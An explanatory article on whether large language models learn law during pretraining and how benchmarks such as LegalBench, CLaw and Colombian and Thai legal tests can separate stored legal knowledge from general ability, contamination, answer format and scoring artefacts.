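# Do large language models learn the law in pretraining, and how can this be tested across model families?

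## What it means for a language model to know the law

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People ask these programs legal questions, and researchers test them on bar exam questions, statutes and court decisions. Scores differ widely between models. A plausible explanation is that some models learned more law than others from their training text, but this is hard to test because a model can also do well on a legal test for reasons that have little to do with law.

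For a language model, knowing the law means only that its parameters hold information about the law and that it can use this information without being given any legal text. Whether it understands law as a judge does is a separate question.

Federal courts in the United States may hear only certain kinds of cases. One kind is a dispute between citizens of different states with enough money at stake, and the power to hear it is called diversity jurisdiction. In govinfo's official copy, the statute *Diversity of citizenship; amount in controversy; costs* requires a sum in dispute that "exceeds the sum or value of $75,000, exclusive of interest and costs". A model that gives this figure from memory has stored a piece of law.

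### How law gets into a model

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for any given input. They start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and training adjusts them. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The developer tries to minimize the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ that actually came next.

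Suppose the training text includes the diversity statute. Each time the phrase "exceeds the sum or value of" appears, training adjusts the model's parameters to make "$75,000" a little more probable as the continuation. After enough repetitions, the model completes the phrase correctly, though nobody has entered a rule in a database. It is hard to find out what law a model contains partly because the figure depends on parameters that the model also uses for everything else it does.

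Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse requests. Developers train it on example dialogues, on pairs of better and worse answers, and often on tasks with an automatic reward. *Position* (2025) points out that these steps differ among model families. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe and usually differ in size.

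The amount of text used at each stage of training suggests that models learn most of their law during pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of text, then trained on about 100 billion more in "mid-training", a late part of base-model training that uses a narrower mix of text, in this case science and reasoning. Post-training followed. The developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from every stage, so anyone can test the model before and after each one.

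According to an influential view, post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model the format and style of its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, traces this view to work from 2023 and notes that models often represent more than their answers show. Evidence about factual knowledge in general also suggests that it comes mainly from pretraining. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary small models with versions pretrained on anonymised text. On one set of factual questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7% after ordinary pretraining and 3.9% after pretraining on anonymised text.

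Models may not learn law the way they learn facts in general, though, and a developer can teach it on purpose. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of models built for legal work, whose training has one stage for memorising statutes and another for applying them. So a high score from a finished model does not by itself show that the model learned the law in pretraining.

### What a legal test may be testing

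"The law" covers several kinds of information, and a model may have one without the others.

The most literal kinds of legal knowledge are a provision's wording and its citation. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the two separately for Chinese statutes. In one task the model gets a location in the law and must supply the text, and in the other it gets the text and must supply the location. Knowing the content of a rule is different from both. For diversity jurisdiction, codified at 28 U.S.C. § 1332(a), a model may state correctly that the parties must come from different states and that more than $75,000 must be in dispute, yet garble the statutory sentence or give the wrong section number. How much such errors matter depends on the reader, since a wrong citation would bother a judge reading a brief much more than garbled wording would bother a client.

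Knowing the law also includes knowing facts about cases. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a company's "principal place of business", for the purposes of diversity jurisdiction, is the place from which its senior officers direct and control it. That is the case's holding, the legal rule that the decision establishes. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew up fourteen kinds of question about a case, from whether it exists, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion to what its central holding is. They expected questions about basic facts to be easier because the answers appear in a case's caption or summary, while identifying the holding requires some understanding of the whole opinion.

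Law also goes out of date. The threshold for diversity jurisdiction was $10,000 after 1958, $50,000 from 1989 and $75,000 from 1997, and a corpus that spans those decades contains all three figures, each of them once correct. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that the law they cite had since changed in 23% to 67% of them, depending on the court. A model can therefore know a rule without knowing whether it is still in force. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a set of questions on Korean law, treats knowing whether a rule is in force as a separate ability. Whether a model knows this also depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. If a legislature amends a statute between the cutoffs of two equally capable models, they may well give different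 answers.

Finally, legal rules differ from place to place. The diversity statute is the same in every federal court, but a court hearing a diversity case generally applies state law to the dispute itself, so a lawyer also has to know which rule each state follows. *Place Matters* (2025) points out that knowing the law of one place need not mean knowing the law of another equally well. *CrossLex* (2026) poses the same legal issue under the law of China, California and Germany, with wrong answers designed to catch models that confuse the jurisdictions or swap their rules.

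Knowing the law is different from being able to apply a rule that someone has supplied. Three questions about diversity jurisdiction show the difference.

"How much money must be in dispute, and which statute sets the amount?" needs only recall.

If the prompt states the rule that the amount in dispute must exceed $75,000, a model that reads carefully can work out that a federal court may not hear an Ohioan's suit against a Texan for exactly $75,000, even if it has no stored knowledge of the law.

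The third question requires both recalling the law and applying it. It is adapted from *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of legal tasks. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work, and runs a factory in Florida. Amy, a citizen of California, sues it for $200,000. Can a federal court hear the case under diversity jurisdiction? With no rule supplied, the model has to recall that the parties must be citizens of different states, that a corporation is a citizen of both the state that chartered it and the state where it has its principal place of business, and that *Hertz* locates that place where the senior officers direct the company. Applying these rules, BusinessMart and Amy are both citizens of California, so the answer is no. A model that answers yes may not have learned *Hertz*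 and may have relied on the Texas sales, or it may have recalled the rule but misapplied it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. A correct "no" is also weak evidence, because random guessing would be right half the time.

Researchers separate recall from application by changing what they give the model. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question, without sources or tools. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests obscure facts this way. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains the relevant law. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) runs bar exam questions both ways, using the closed-book version to measure "knowledge coverage" and the open-book version to measure "evidence-grounded reasoning".

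Models can score much higher when they are given the relevant law. On the Mexican regulatory questions in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models scored 16–36% from memory and 97–100% with the evidence supplied. But an open-book test still partly tests memory if it leaves out some of the law needed, as when Amy's question comes with § 1332(a) but not *Hertz*. If the model has to search for the law itself, the score also depends on how well it searches, which is why Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that arrangement separately.

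### Four explanations of a high score

A high score on a legal test may come from stored legal knowledge, general ability, contamination, or ease with the answer format, and more than one of these can contribute to the same score. The question here is whether the model has stored legal knowledge, so the other three are alternative explanations.

General ability is what makes a model good at most tests, whatever their subject. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Subject matter often adds little to it. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a study of a very hard exam across many fields, subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of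 right and wrong answers, though 29 models are too few to rule out weaker subject-specific abilities. According to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most subjects rank models much as general ability does, but college mathematics ranks them quite differently. So a model could have a particular strength in law, but a high law score is poor evidence of one until somebody has compared it with the model's scores in other subjects.

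Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes a test's questions or answers. Research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) finds that a small leak is enough to inflate a score, even when the leaked questions are paraphrases. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues conclude that contamination has partly inflated scores on a standard set of tax-law problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores on the law questions of MMLU, a widely used multi-subject test, fell 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. The study attributes the fall to familiarity with the original phrasing, though some of it may be because indirect questions are harder.

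Contamination is easy to confuse with learning the law, since both come from training text. A model could learn law from the *Hertz* opinion, but if its training text includes the BusinessMart problem with its answer, it could also learn the answer to the test. The problem has been public since 2023, so this is quite likely for recent models. Bar exam questions published with worked solutions are harder to classify because they teach both the rule and the answer.

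Some tests let a model pick from a short list of answers, which can affect its score. On 300 Polish law questions with three options each, the model in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) got 92.7% right with no statute in the prompt and 94.3% with the right article included. The study attributes this to the model's ability to eliminate wrong options, helped by the Polish legal material in its training. Format can also reverse a ranking. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same abstract puzzles with and without answer options. With options, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

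A researcher can tell the explanations apart by supplying the law, altering it or taking it away. To alter it, the researcher might put a made-up threshold of $90,000 in the prompt and ask about an Ohioan who sues a Texan for $80,000. A federal court can hear that case under the real statute but not under the altered one.

| If the high score comes from | Law supplied | Law altered in the prompt | Law removed |
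|---|---|---|---|
| Stored legal knowledge | Little gain, while less informed models catch up | The lead disappears, and the old rule may intrude on the answer | The lead is at its widest |
| General ability | The lead remains | The lead remains, because the model follows the new text | The score falls to what the question's own wording allows |
| Contamination | Little change | The score falls, because the model repeats the answer to the original question | The score stays high on the original questions |
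| Ease with the answer format | Little gain | The score falls if the change makes a different option correct | Little loss until the answer options go too |

Stored knowledge and contamination predict nearly the same results in all three columns, but a new question on the same rule distinguishes them. A model that has learned the $75,000 threshold can apply it to parties and sums it has not seen before, unlike a model that has learned only the answer to a published problem. Kordjamshidi and colleagues vary both the tax rules and the figures in the cases for this kind of reason.

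General ability and stored knowledge are also hard to separate because both tend to increase with model size. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests models whose pretraining text can be inspected and finds that the larger ones recall more from that text. A large model that beats a small one on a closed-book law test may therefore have learned more about every subject, rather than about law in particular.

### Two questions in one

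Whether language models learn the law in pretraining and whether models from different families can be compared on this are separate questions that need separate evidence.

To show that a model learned the law in pretraining, a researcher would ideally test the base model, before any post-training, and know what legal text the developer used. The best evidence would come from comparing two models that differ only in that text. For many of the strongest models, none of this is available. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that models available only through a company's own service come with no base model to test, so researchers cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effects of the model's other characteristics.

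Models within a family often share much of their training text, so size is the main difference to allow for. Comparing models across families is harder because they also differ in training text, knowledge cutoff, post-training and how readily they decline to answer. Each of these is a confound, a difference other than the one under study that could also explain a gap in scores. If one company's model beats another's by ten points on closed-book questions about diversity jurisdiction, its pretraining text may have contained more American procedure, it may be larger, or the other model may have declined questions on which it was unsure.

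Showing that models learn law in pretraining does not establish which models know more law, and vice versa. Training the same small model with and without court opinions could show that legal text matters, but it would not rank commercial models. A careful closed-book comparison could show that one model recalls more Thai law than another, but not whether it learned that law in pretraining or in later legal training.

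## What benchmark scores show when models of different sizes and developers are compared

LegalBench, the collection that supplied the BusinessMart problem, is an early source of the argument that some models absorbed more law than others. Guha and colleagues assembled it from 36 datasets. Some were already public, legal scholars had coded others by hand but never released them, and lawyers wrote the rest for the project. The 162 tasks cover six kinds of legal work: spotting an issue, recalling a rule, applying it, reaching a conclusion, interpreting a text, and understanding what a passage does in an argument. In 2023 the group tested 20 models from 11 families, in four size classes. Seventeen had published sizes of roughly 3, 7 or 13 billion parameters. The other three, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, formed the class of large commercial models, which the group believed to have hundreds of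 billions of parameters.

Only five of the tasks test rule recall. One consists of open questions, such as what the federal rules require before a court certifies a class action (numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy). In another, the model must supply the citation for a passage of legal text. The other three use yes/no questions about the correctness of a citation, citizenship law in different countries, and ethics rules for New York judges. The table gives average scores out of 100 for ten of the models.

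| Model | Parameters | Rule recall | Issue-spotting | Conclusion | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 59.2 | 82.9 | 89.9 | 75.2 |
| Claude-1 | undisclosed | 57.7 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 46.3 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| WizardLM-13B | 13 billion | 38.0 | 24.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 37.7 | 50.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 36.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 64.4 |
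| Vicuna-13B | 13 billion | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 40.0 |
| Incite-7B-Base | 7 billion | 36.2 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| Incite-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 35.6 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 33.7 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 47.7 |

Models of about the same size got very different scores. Flan-T5-XXL beat the slightly larger Vicuna-13B on every kind of task and nearly doubled its score on issue-spotting. Guha and colleagues took this as a sign that pretraining data, model design and instruction tuning (the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions) all affect performance. Flan-T5-XXL also beat GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 on issue-spotting, where the prompt contains the text to classify, but it trailed Claude-1 by 22 points on recall, where the model has to supply the law from memory.

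Claude-1 is the most suggestive case. It trailed GPT-4 by 8 to 25 points on issue-spotting, conclusions, interpretation and rhetoric, but by only 1.5 on recall, and it beat GPT-4 on three of the five recall tasks. If GPT-4's lead elsewhere reflects general ability, Claude-1 may have stored more law than its general ability would predict. Guha and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. They wrote that it is "difficult to explain why this is the case" because so little is known about how either company built its models.

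The Incite models allow a cleaner comparison because their developer released the same 7-billion-parameter model in base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised scores by 4 to 8 points on four of the five kinds of task in the main results, while the score on the fifth, recall, fell by 0.6 points. This fits the view that post-training mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

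But the small models' recall scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are close to what a model could get by guessing. On a yes/no task, LegalBench averages the accuracy on the "yes" items and the "no" items, so a model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, gets 50. A model that guessed on the three yes/no tasks and got nothing right on the other two would average 30. LLaMA-2-7B's 33.7 and both Incite scores are barely above that. Instruction tuning may have left Incite's recall unchanged because the model had little legal knowledge to recall.

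### What else differs between the models

A researcher can attribute a difference in recall between two models to their legal training text only after ruling out every other difference between them as the cause.

Larger models tend to remember more facts of every kind, so comparisons should first correct for size, but the developers of many commercial models do not publish it. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compares models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini, whose size it lists as undisclosed. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a test on Romanian legislation, also lacks sizes for GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5. Even a published size can be ambiguous. Qwen3-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token. The total is probably the better guide to how much law such a model can store, while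 the smaller figure better reflects how much computation it needs to run.

A model's training text can matter more than its size. The 8-billion-parameter version of *LegalOne*, which its developers trained further on legal material, performs about as well on two Chinese legal benchmarks as general models many times larger. Because this further training taught more than recall, the result does not show how much of the gain comes from knowledge.

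Comparing law with another subject can help show whether a difference between models is specific to law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested seven models closed-book on three sets of law questions from MMLU and three medical sets matched for difficulty and style. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91.7% on medicine and 87.3% on law, while GPT-OSS 120B averaged 90.1% and 77.6%. General ability alone does not easily explain a gap six times wider in law than in medicine. The medical gap may be small partly because two models scoring above 90% have little room to differ, and Gemini may also have seen more of these old, publicly available law questions. Still, this pattern looks more like a difference in legal training than anything a plain ranking shows.

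Training length is harder to study because outsiders rarely know it. Among the 2023 models, recall rose by almost 9 points from the 3-billion-parameter Incite model to the 7-billion one, but by less than one point from the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model to the 6.7-billion one. The two families may have differed in training length, training text or both, and the scores are not enough to tell which. Comparing versions of a model has the same problem. On LegalBench, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters now scores 77.18%, while Llama 2 of the same size scores 62.43%. Both come from the same developer, but the text, training and post-training may all have changed between them.

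Post-training can also differ by language. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B correctly answered more than twice as many open-ended questions from Taiwan's legal examinations as GPT-4o. On LegalBench, which leans heavily towards American law, the two models score about the same. The researchers suggest that more Chinese data in post-training may partly explain Qwen's lead. If so, the gap between the two families is real but is weak evidence of what they learned in pretraining.

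Some gaps in scores have nothing to do with law. Vicuna-7B scored 3.9 on LegalBench's issue-spotting, which consists almost entirely of yes/no tasks. Ignorance of the law can't explain that score, because random guessing would score about 50. Guha and colleagues found that the model often produced blank space or random characters, which were counted as wrong answers. Claude-1 might also have scored badly because of the format of its answers. When the researchers didn't follow Anthropic's advice on how to lay out a prompt, they had trouble extracting answers from the model's text, so they wrote a special version of the prompt for it. This was sensible, but it means that Claude-1 was not tested in quite the same way as the other models.

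Ordinary prompts also affect scores a great deal. Guha and colleagues made five prompts for each of eight yes/no tasks, varying only the four worked examples, which they drew at random. For the 7-billion-parameter Incite model, the best prompt beat the worst by more than 20 points on a task about whether one court decision overrules another. In a trial on five tasks, rewriting technical instructions in plain language raised GPT-3.5's scores on four, by up to 21 points, and lowered its score on the fifth. Guha and colleagues therefore describe their scores as a lower bound on ability. Lower bounds are a poor basis for comparing models, because one model's score may be just under its real ability and another's far below. Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem somewhat, but only five tasks test recall.

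Part of a good score on the multiple-choice MMLU law sets comes from recognising what a correct option looks like. Molfetta and colleagues deleted the questions and left only the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still picked the right option 65% of the time, and GPT-OSS 120B did so 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers instead replaced the right option with "None of the provided options is correct", the two models lost 35 and 31 points. Models may differ in this skill, as they do in legal knowledge.

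Refusals particularly affect the strongest models. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that decline some requests, and the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could either let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead or count a refusal as a failure. The testing company Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer, which happened on about 8% of tasks in the company's general index. Most of those were science questions, so the effect on a legal test is probably smaller, but a score for Claude Fable 5 may still partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

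Reasoning time is the easiest confound to isolate, because a tester can run the same model with and without extended reasoning. Vals AI, a company that tests commercial models, keeps running LegalBench on new releases, and its standings for 13 October 2026 list several models both ways. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76.08% with extended reasoning and 65.96% without it. Both runs use the same parameters, so the ten-point difference does not reflect a difference in stored legal knowledge. Extended reasoning may help a model retrieve what it has stored, but it cannot add to it. The effect varies by model, with Claude Opus 4.5 gaining less than two points from reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4 losing nearly one.

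The choice of marker can also change the ranking. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on law exams and on writing arguments about real Chinese cases without looking anything up. A version of GPT-5.5 marked all the answers. On the cases, it gave GPT-5.5 High 92.8 and Gemini 3 Flash Low 73.3. Two Chinese lawyers, who did not know which model had written which answer, gave the same models 77.9 and 85.4. The lawyers read answers to only ten of the 276 prompts, so their ranking is uncertain too. But GPT-5.5 High's lead of about 20 points is weak evidence about either model, because it reversed when the marker changed.

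The last confound is contamination. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some LegalBench tasks might already have leaked into pretraining data. Two of the tasks come from SARA, a set of American tax problems. Kordjamshidi and colleagues estimated how much of SARA each model had been trained on by mixing an original problem with close paraphrases and asking the model to pick out the original. They then corrected for any bias toward a particular position in the list. On a scale where 0% means guessing, the lowest estimates ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

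With the tax rules in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro judged 99% of the original yes/no problems involving arithmetic correctly, and GPT-4o judged 80%. After the researchers altered figures in both the rules and the cases, Gemini fell to 75% and GPT-4o stayed at 80%. The new problems may be harder in places, since their false statements miss the correct tax by only 1–5%. Even so, Gemini's 19-point lead on the original problems disappeared when the figures changed.

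Answers can also leak through the prompt. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines tests built from court registries, whose records sometimes contain the label the model has to predict. No model stood out when the label names were visible. When the researchers masked them, eight of the nine models lost up to 48 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4. Such leaks can therefore hide real differences between model families as well as create false ones.

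### Comparing siblings

Comparing models within a family can reduce these problems. Models in the same family usually share a prompt format, a refusal policy and much of their training text, so most of the differences above shrink or disappear. The table shows how models within each family rank in Vals AI's standings, in percent.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | Nano: 50.13 | Mini: 81.77 | GPT 5: 86.02 |
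| GPT 4.1 | Nano: 61.06 | Mini: 78.04 | GPT 4.1: 83.10 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion: 51.87 | 13 billion: 53.70 | 70 billion: 62.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion: 69.56 | – | 72 billion: 79.40 |
| GPT OSS | 20 billion: 70.85 | – | 120 billion: 75.94 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion: 68.14 | – | 27 billion: 67.98 |

Model size explains much of the ranking within each family but much less of the gap between families. The larger model in a family nearly always scores higher, though Gemma 2 is an exception. In both Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, a tenfold increase in parameters comes with a gain of about ten points. But the smallest Qwen 2.5 beats the largest Llama 2 by seven points with a tenth of the parameters.

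A difference in legal training text would show up in that distance, but so would every other difference. A single model can also be a misleading guide to its family. GPT 5 Nano scores below the smallest Llama 2, a model from 2023, but OpenAI's later GPT 5.4 Nano reaches 77.92%. GPT 5 Nano's low score probably reflects how it answers rather than what a small model can know.

Models in the same family also differ in more than parameter count. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. The larger model may also train on more text or go through more post-training. A comparison within a family therefore shows what happens when a developer puts more resources into a model,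 including but not limited to more parameters.

Comparing sizes within one family also does not control for general ability, because the larger model is better at nearly everything. In tests by Molfetta and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 scored 7.6 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version in professional law and 9.8 points higher in professional medicine. A higher law score therefore does not show that the larger model learned more law in particular. A regression can partly adjust for general ability, but only with several sizes from each of several families.

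Commercial families add a further complication because their models often date from different times. Han and colleagues compare six pairs of models, each from a single developer, and caution that these comparisons do not isolate size, checkpoint or reasoning. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 tied on law exams, but the automatic marker scored Grok 4.5 almost 15 points higher on the relevance of the legal authorities it cited. This looks like a gain in recall that the exams missed, though it may be smaller than it looks, since the lawyers' overall marks for the two models' case answers differed by only about two points.

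### What tests of other countries' law add

If companies trained their models on different amounts of law, each model family might be strong in some areas, such as tax, and weak in others, such as criminal procedure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) allows a check for this pattern because it tested 15 models on ten areas of Colombian law. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without search. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 25% for guessing.

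No such profile appeared. Models ranked in much the same order from one area of law to the next. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, the groups matched overall strength rather than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These results suggest that the models differ in overall strength, with little sign that one company's models were trained on a distinctive body of Colombian law. But each area had only 20 to 53 questions, too few to reveal a modest specialism, and the strongest models may well have been trained on more of everything, including Colombian law.

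The same study found that its two reasoning models averaged 70.2%, while its general-purpose models averaged 75.2%. Manrique and colleagues suggest that coverage of the law matters more than reasoning on a test made up largely of recall questions. They call the comparison exploratory, and two models are too few to establish this. The result is consistent with LegalBench, which hinted in 2023 that a model's recall of the law can be better or worse than its other legal skills.

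Models are much more sharply divided on Thai law. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models, only five of the open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download) recalled any Thai law without a search tool. A general index of model intelligence matched the broad tiers in their ranking but did not predict the order among the best models. General ability therefore seems to explain the large differences but not the small ones at the top, which could come from legal knowledge, skill at searching, or noise.

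### What a nearly saturated benchmark can still show

LegalBench has become much less useful for separating strong models. Vals AI now lists 151 models, led by Claude Fable 5 (88.56%), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). The top 20 models lie within three points of one another, the top 50 within five, and 93 models score at least 80%.

Benchmarks saturate when the top models score this close together, which can happen well below 100%. Vals AI retired *CaseLaw v2*, a test on Canadian court decisions, for this reason when the best model had reached only 79.31%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, and a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a small difference between scores is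 meaningful. The 0.05-point difference between Claude Fable 5 and its successor almost certainly is not, given how much the prompt alone can change scores.

LegalBench's overall average is not a sensitive measure of legal knowledge. In nearly 120 of its 162 tasks, the model has to interpret a text supplied in the prompt. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that a high LegalBench score shows how well a model reasons about clear questions that lawyers have already prepared. If every task counted equally, a model that improved from 40% to 90% on all five recall tasks would raise its overall score by about 1.5 points. A model could therefore learn a lot of law and rise only a few places in the ranking, and it could rise just as far by following instructions slightly more carefully.

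Even recall questions need some interpretation. One asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which governs the first notice of a lawsuit. In a comparison Vals AI published, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 chose Rule 5, which also concerns notice but covers the service of later papers. The two models evidently had learned what Rule 5 covers, and lost the point because they did not take "notice" to mean notice of the suit.

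A nearly saturated benchmark can still identify a weak model and show change over time. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 64.37%, well below today's leading models. The hardest questions may also remain informative. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a test is saturated or contaminated, most of the remaining signal lies in the few items that are still difficult and that models have not seen.

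The Colombian results suggest caution about treating hard questions as a measure of legal knowledge. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 questions correctly, so those questions can't distinguish them. But when Manrique and colleagues inspected the ten hardest questions, they found two that referred to a document missing from the prompt, one about a court ruling later than the models' training data, and one with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A model that does better on questions like these may know more law, or it may have a later knowledge cutoff or better luck. A lawyer has to read the hard questions before anyone uses them to measure knowledge.

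## Tests that ask a model to recall statutes and citations from memory

The simplest way to find out whether a model has stored a piece of law is to ask for it, with no facts to analyse and no answer options to choose from. Researchers either give the model a citation, such as "28 U.S.C. § 1332(a)", and ask for the provision's text, or give it the text and ask for the citation. The text gives the model far more to go on than a bare section number. A passage about lawsuits between citizens of different states reveals its subject, so a model can often place it in the right part of the code without having stored the section number.

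### How researchers score recall

Chinese statutes divide into articles, paragraphs and subparagraphs, so a citation can be partly right. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy at each level. Article accuracy is the share of answers that name the correct article. Paragraph accuracy also requires the correct paragraph, and subparagraph accuracy requires all three to be correct.

Recited text is harder to mark, and is usually scored by how much of the official wording it reproduces. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the share of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the official text, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A brevity penalty lowers the score of an answer shorter than the official text. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series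 has L words, the official text m and the answer n, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and the score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both measures reward matching the wording rather than getting the law right. The diversity statute requires an amount in controversy that "exceeds the sum or value of $75,000, exclusive of interest and costs". Two possible answers score as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

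| Answer | Is the rule right? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "exceeds the sum or value of $50,000, exclusive of interest and costs" | No, the figure is out of date | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| "must be more than $75,000, not counting interest and costs" | Yes | 0 | 0.36 |

Some researchers add BERTScore, which uses a smaller language model to compare meanings and so gives more credit to a paraphrase. But provisions of the same statute share a lot of vocabulary and style, so a model that recites the wrong one may still score well above zero.

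Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because a model can earn marks by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is s = p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). With four options, a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, this correction lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro from 90.5% to 87.3% and Command R from 57.7% to 43.6%, which widens the gap between them from 33 points to 44.

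The correction is accurate only if a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can rule out two obviously wrong options will do better than chance on questions it doesn't know, so the formula will overstate its knowledge. A tempting wrong option makes the formula understate the model's knowledge, and the Colombian models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

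The formula fails when a model declines to answer some questions. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions. A guesses on the rest and scores 55%, while B declines to answer the rest and scores 40%. The formula corrects A's score to 40% but lowers B's to 20%, though they know the same amount. Subtracting only for wrong answers fixes this. The corrected score is then the share right minus 1/(k − 1) of the share wrong, where k is the number of options. That gives 55 − 45/3 = 40 for A and 40 − 0 = 40 for B.

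When a test has no answer options, a blind guess is almost never right, so a model that can't recall the provision loses nothing by declining to answer. A model that can recall it but declines also scores zero. These abstentions are visible only if the results include how often each model abstained as well as its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Accuracy on attempted questions is misleading by itself, because a model that attempts ten questions out of a hundred and gets nine right would score 90%.

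### GPT-3 and the United States Code

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme ran an early test in both directions for *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). They tested text-davinci-003, then the most capable version of GPT-3, on 530 sections of the United States Code, which contains Congress's permanent statutes. They drew ten sections at random from each of the Code's 53 titles, or subject divisions.

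The text-to-citation test gave GPT-3 the body of a section without its heading or number and asked where it came from. It went on to ask whether the text was from the US Code, then which title, then which section, and stopped at the first wrong answer.

| Result | Share of 530 sections |
|---|---|
| Did not place the text in the US Code | 12% |
| Wrong title | 25% |
| Right title, wrong section | 50% |
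| Right title and section | 13% |

GPT-3 named the right title for 63% of the sections, against about 2% for a random pick. Some of that is probably subject knowledge, since a model that has learned that title 26 is the tax code can place any passage about taxable income. The section numbers are better evidence of stored law. Among the 265 answers with the right title and the wrong section, 36 were off by one and 100 were off by nine or less. A few of these near misses must be luck, because some titles are short, but GPT-3 seems to have learned roughly where in a title a rule sits. It also named the exact section for eight of nine tax provisions that Blair-Stanek and colleagues used in their separate experiments on tax cases. They attribute this to how much people write about those provisions.

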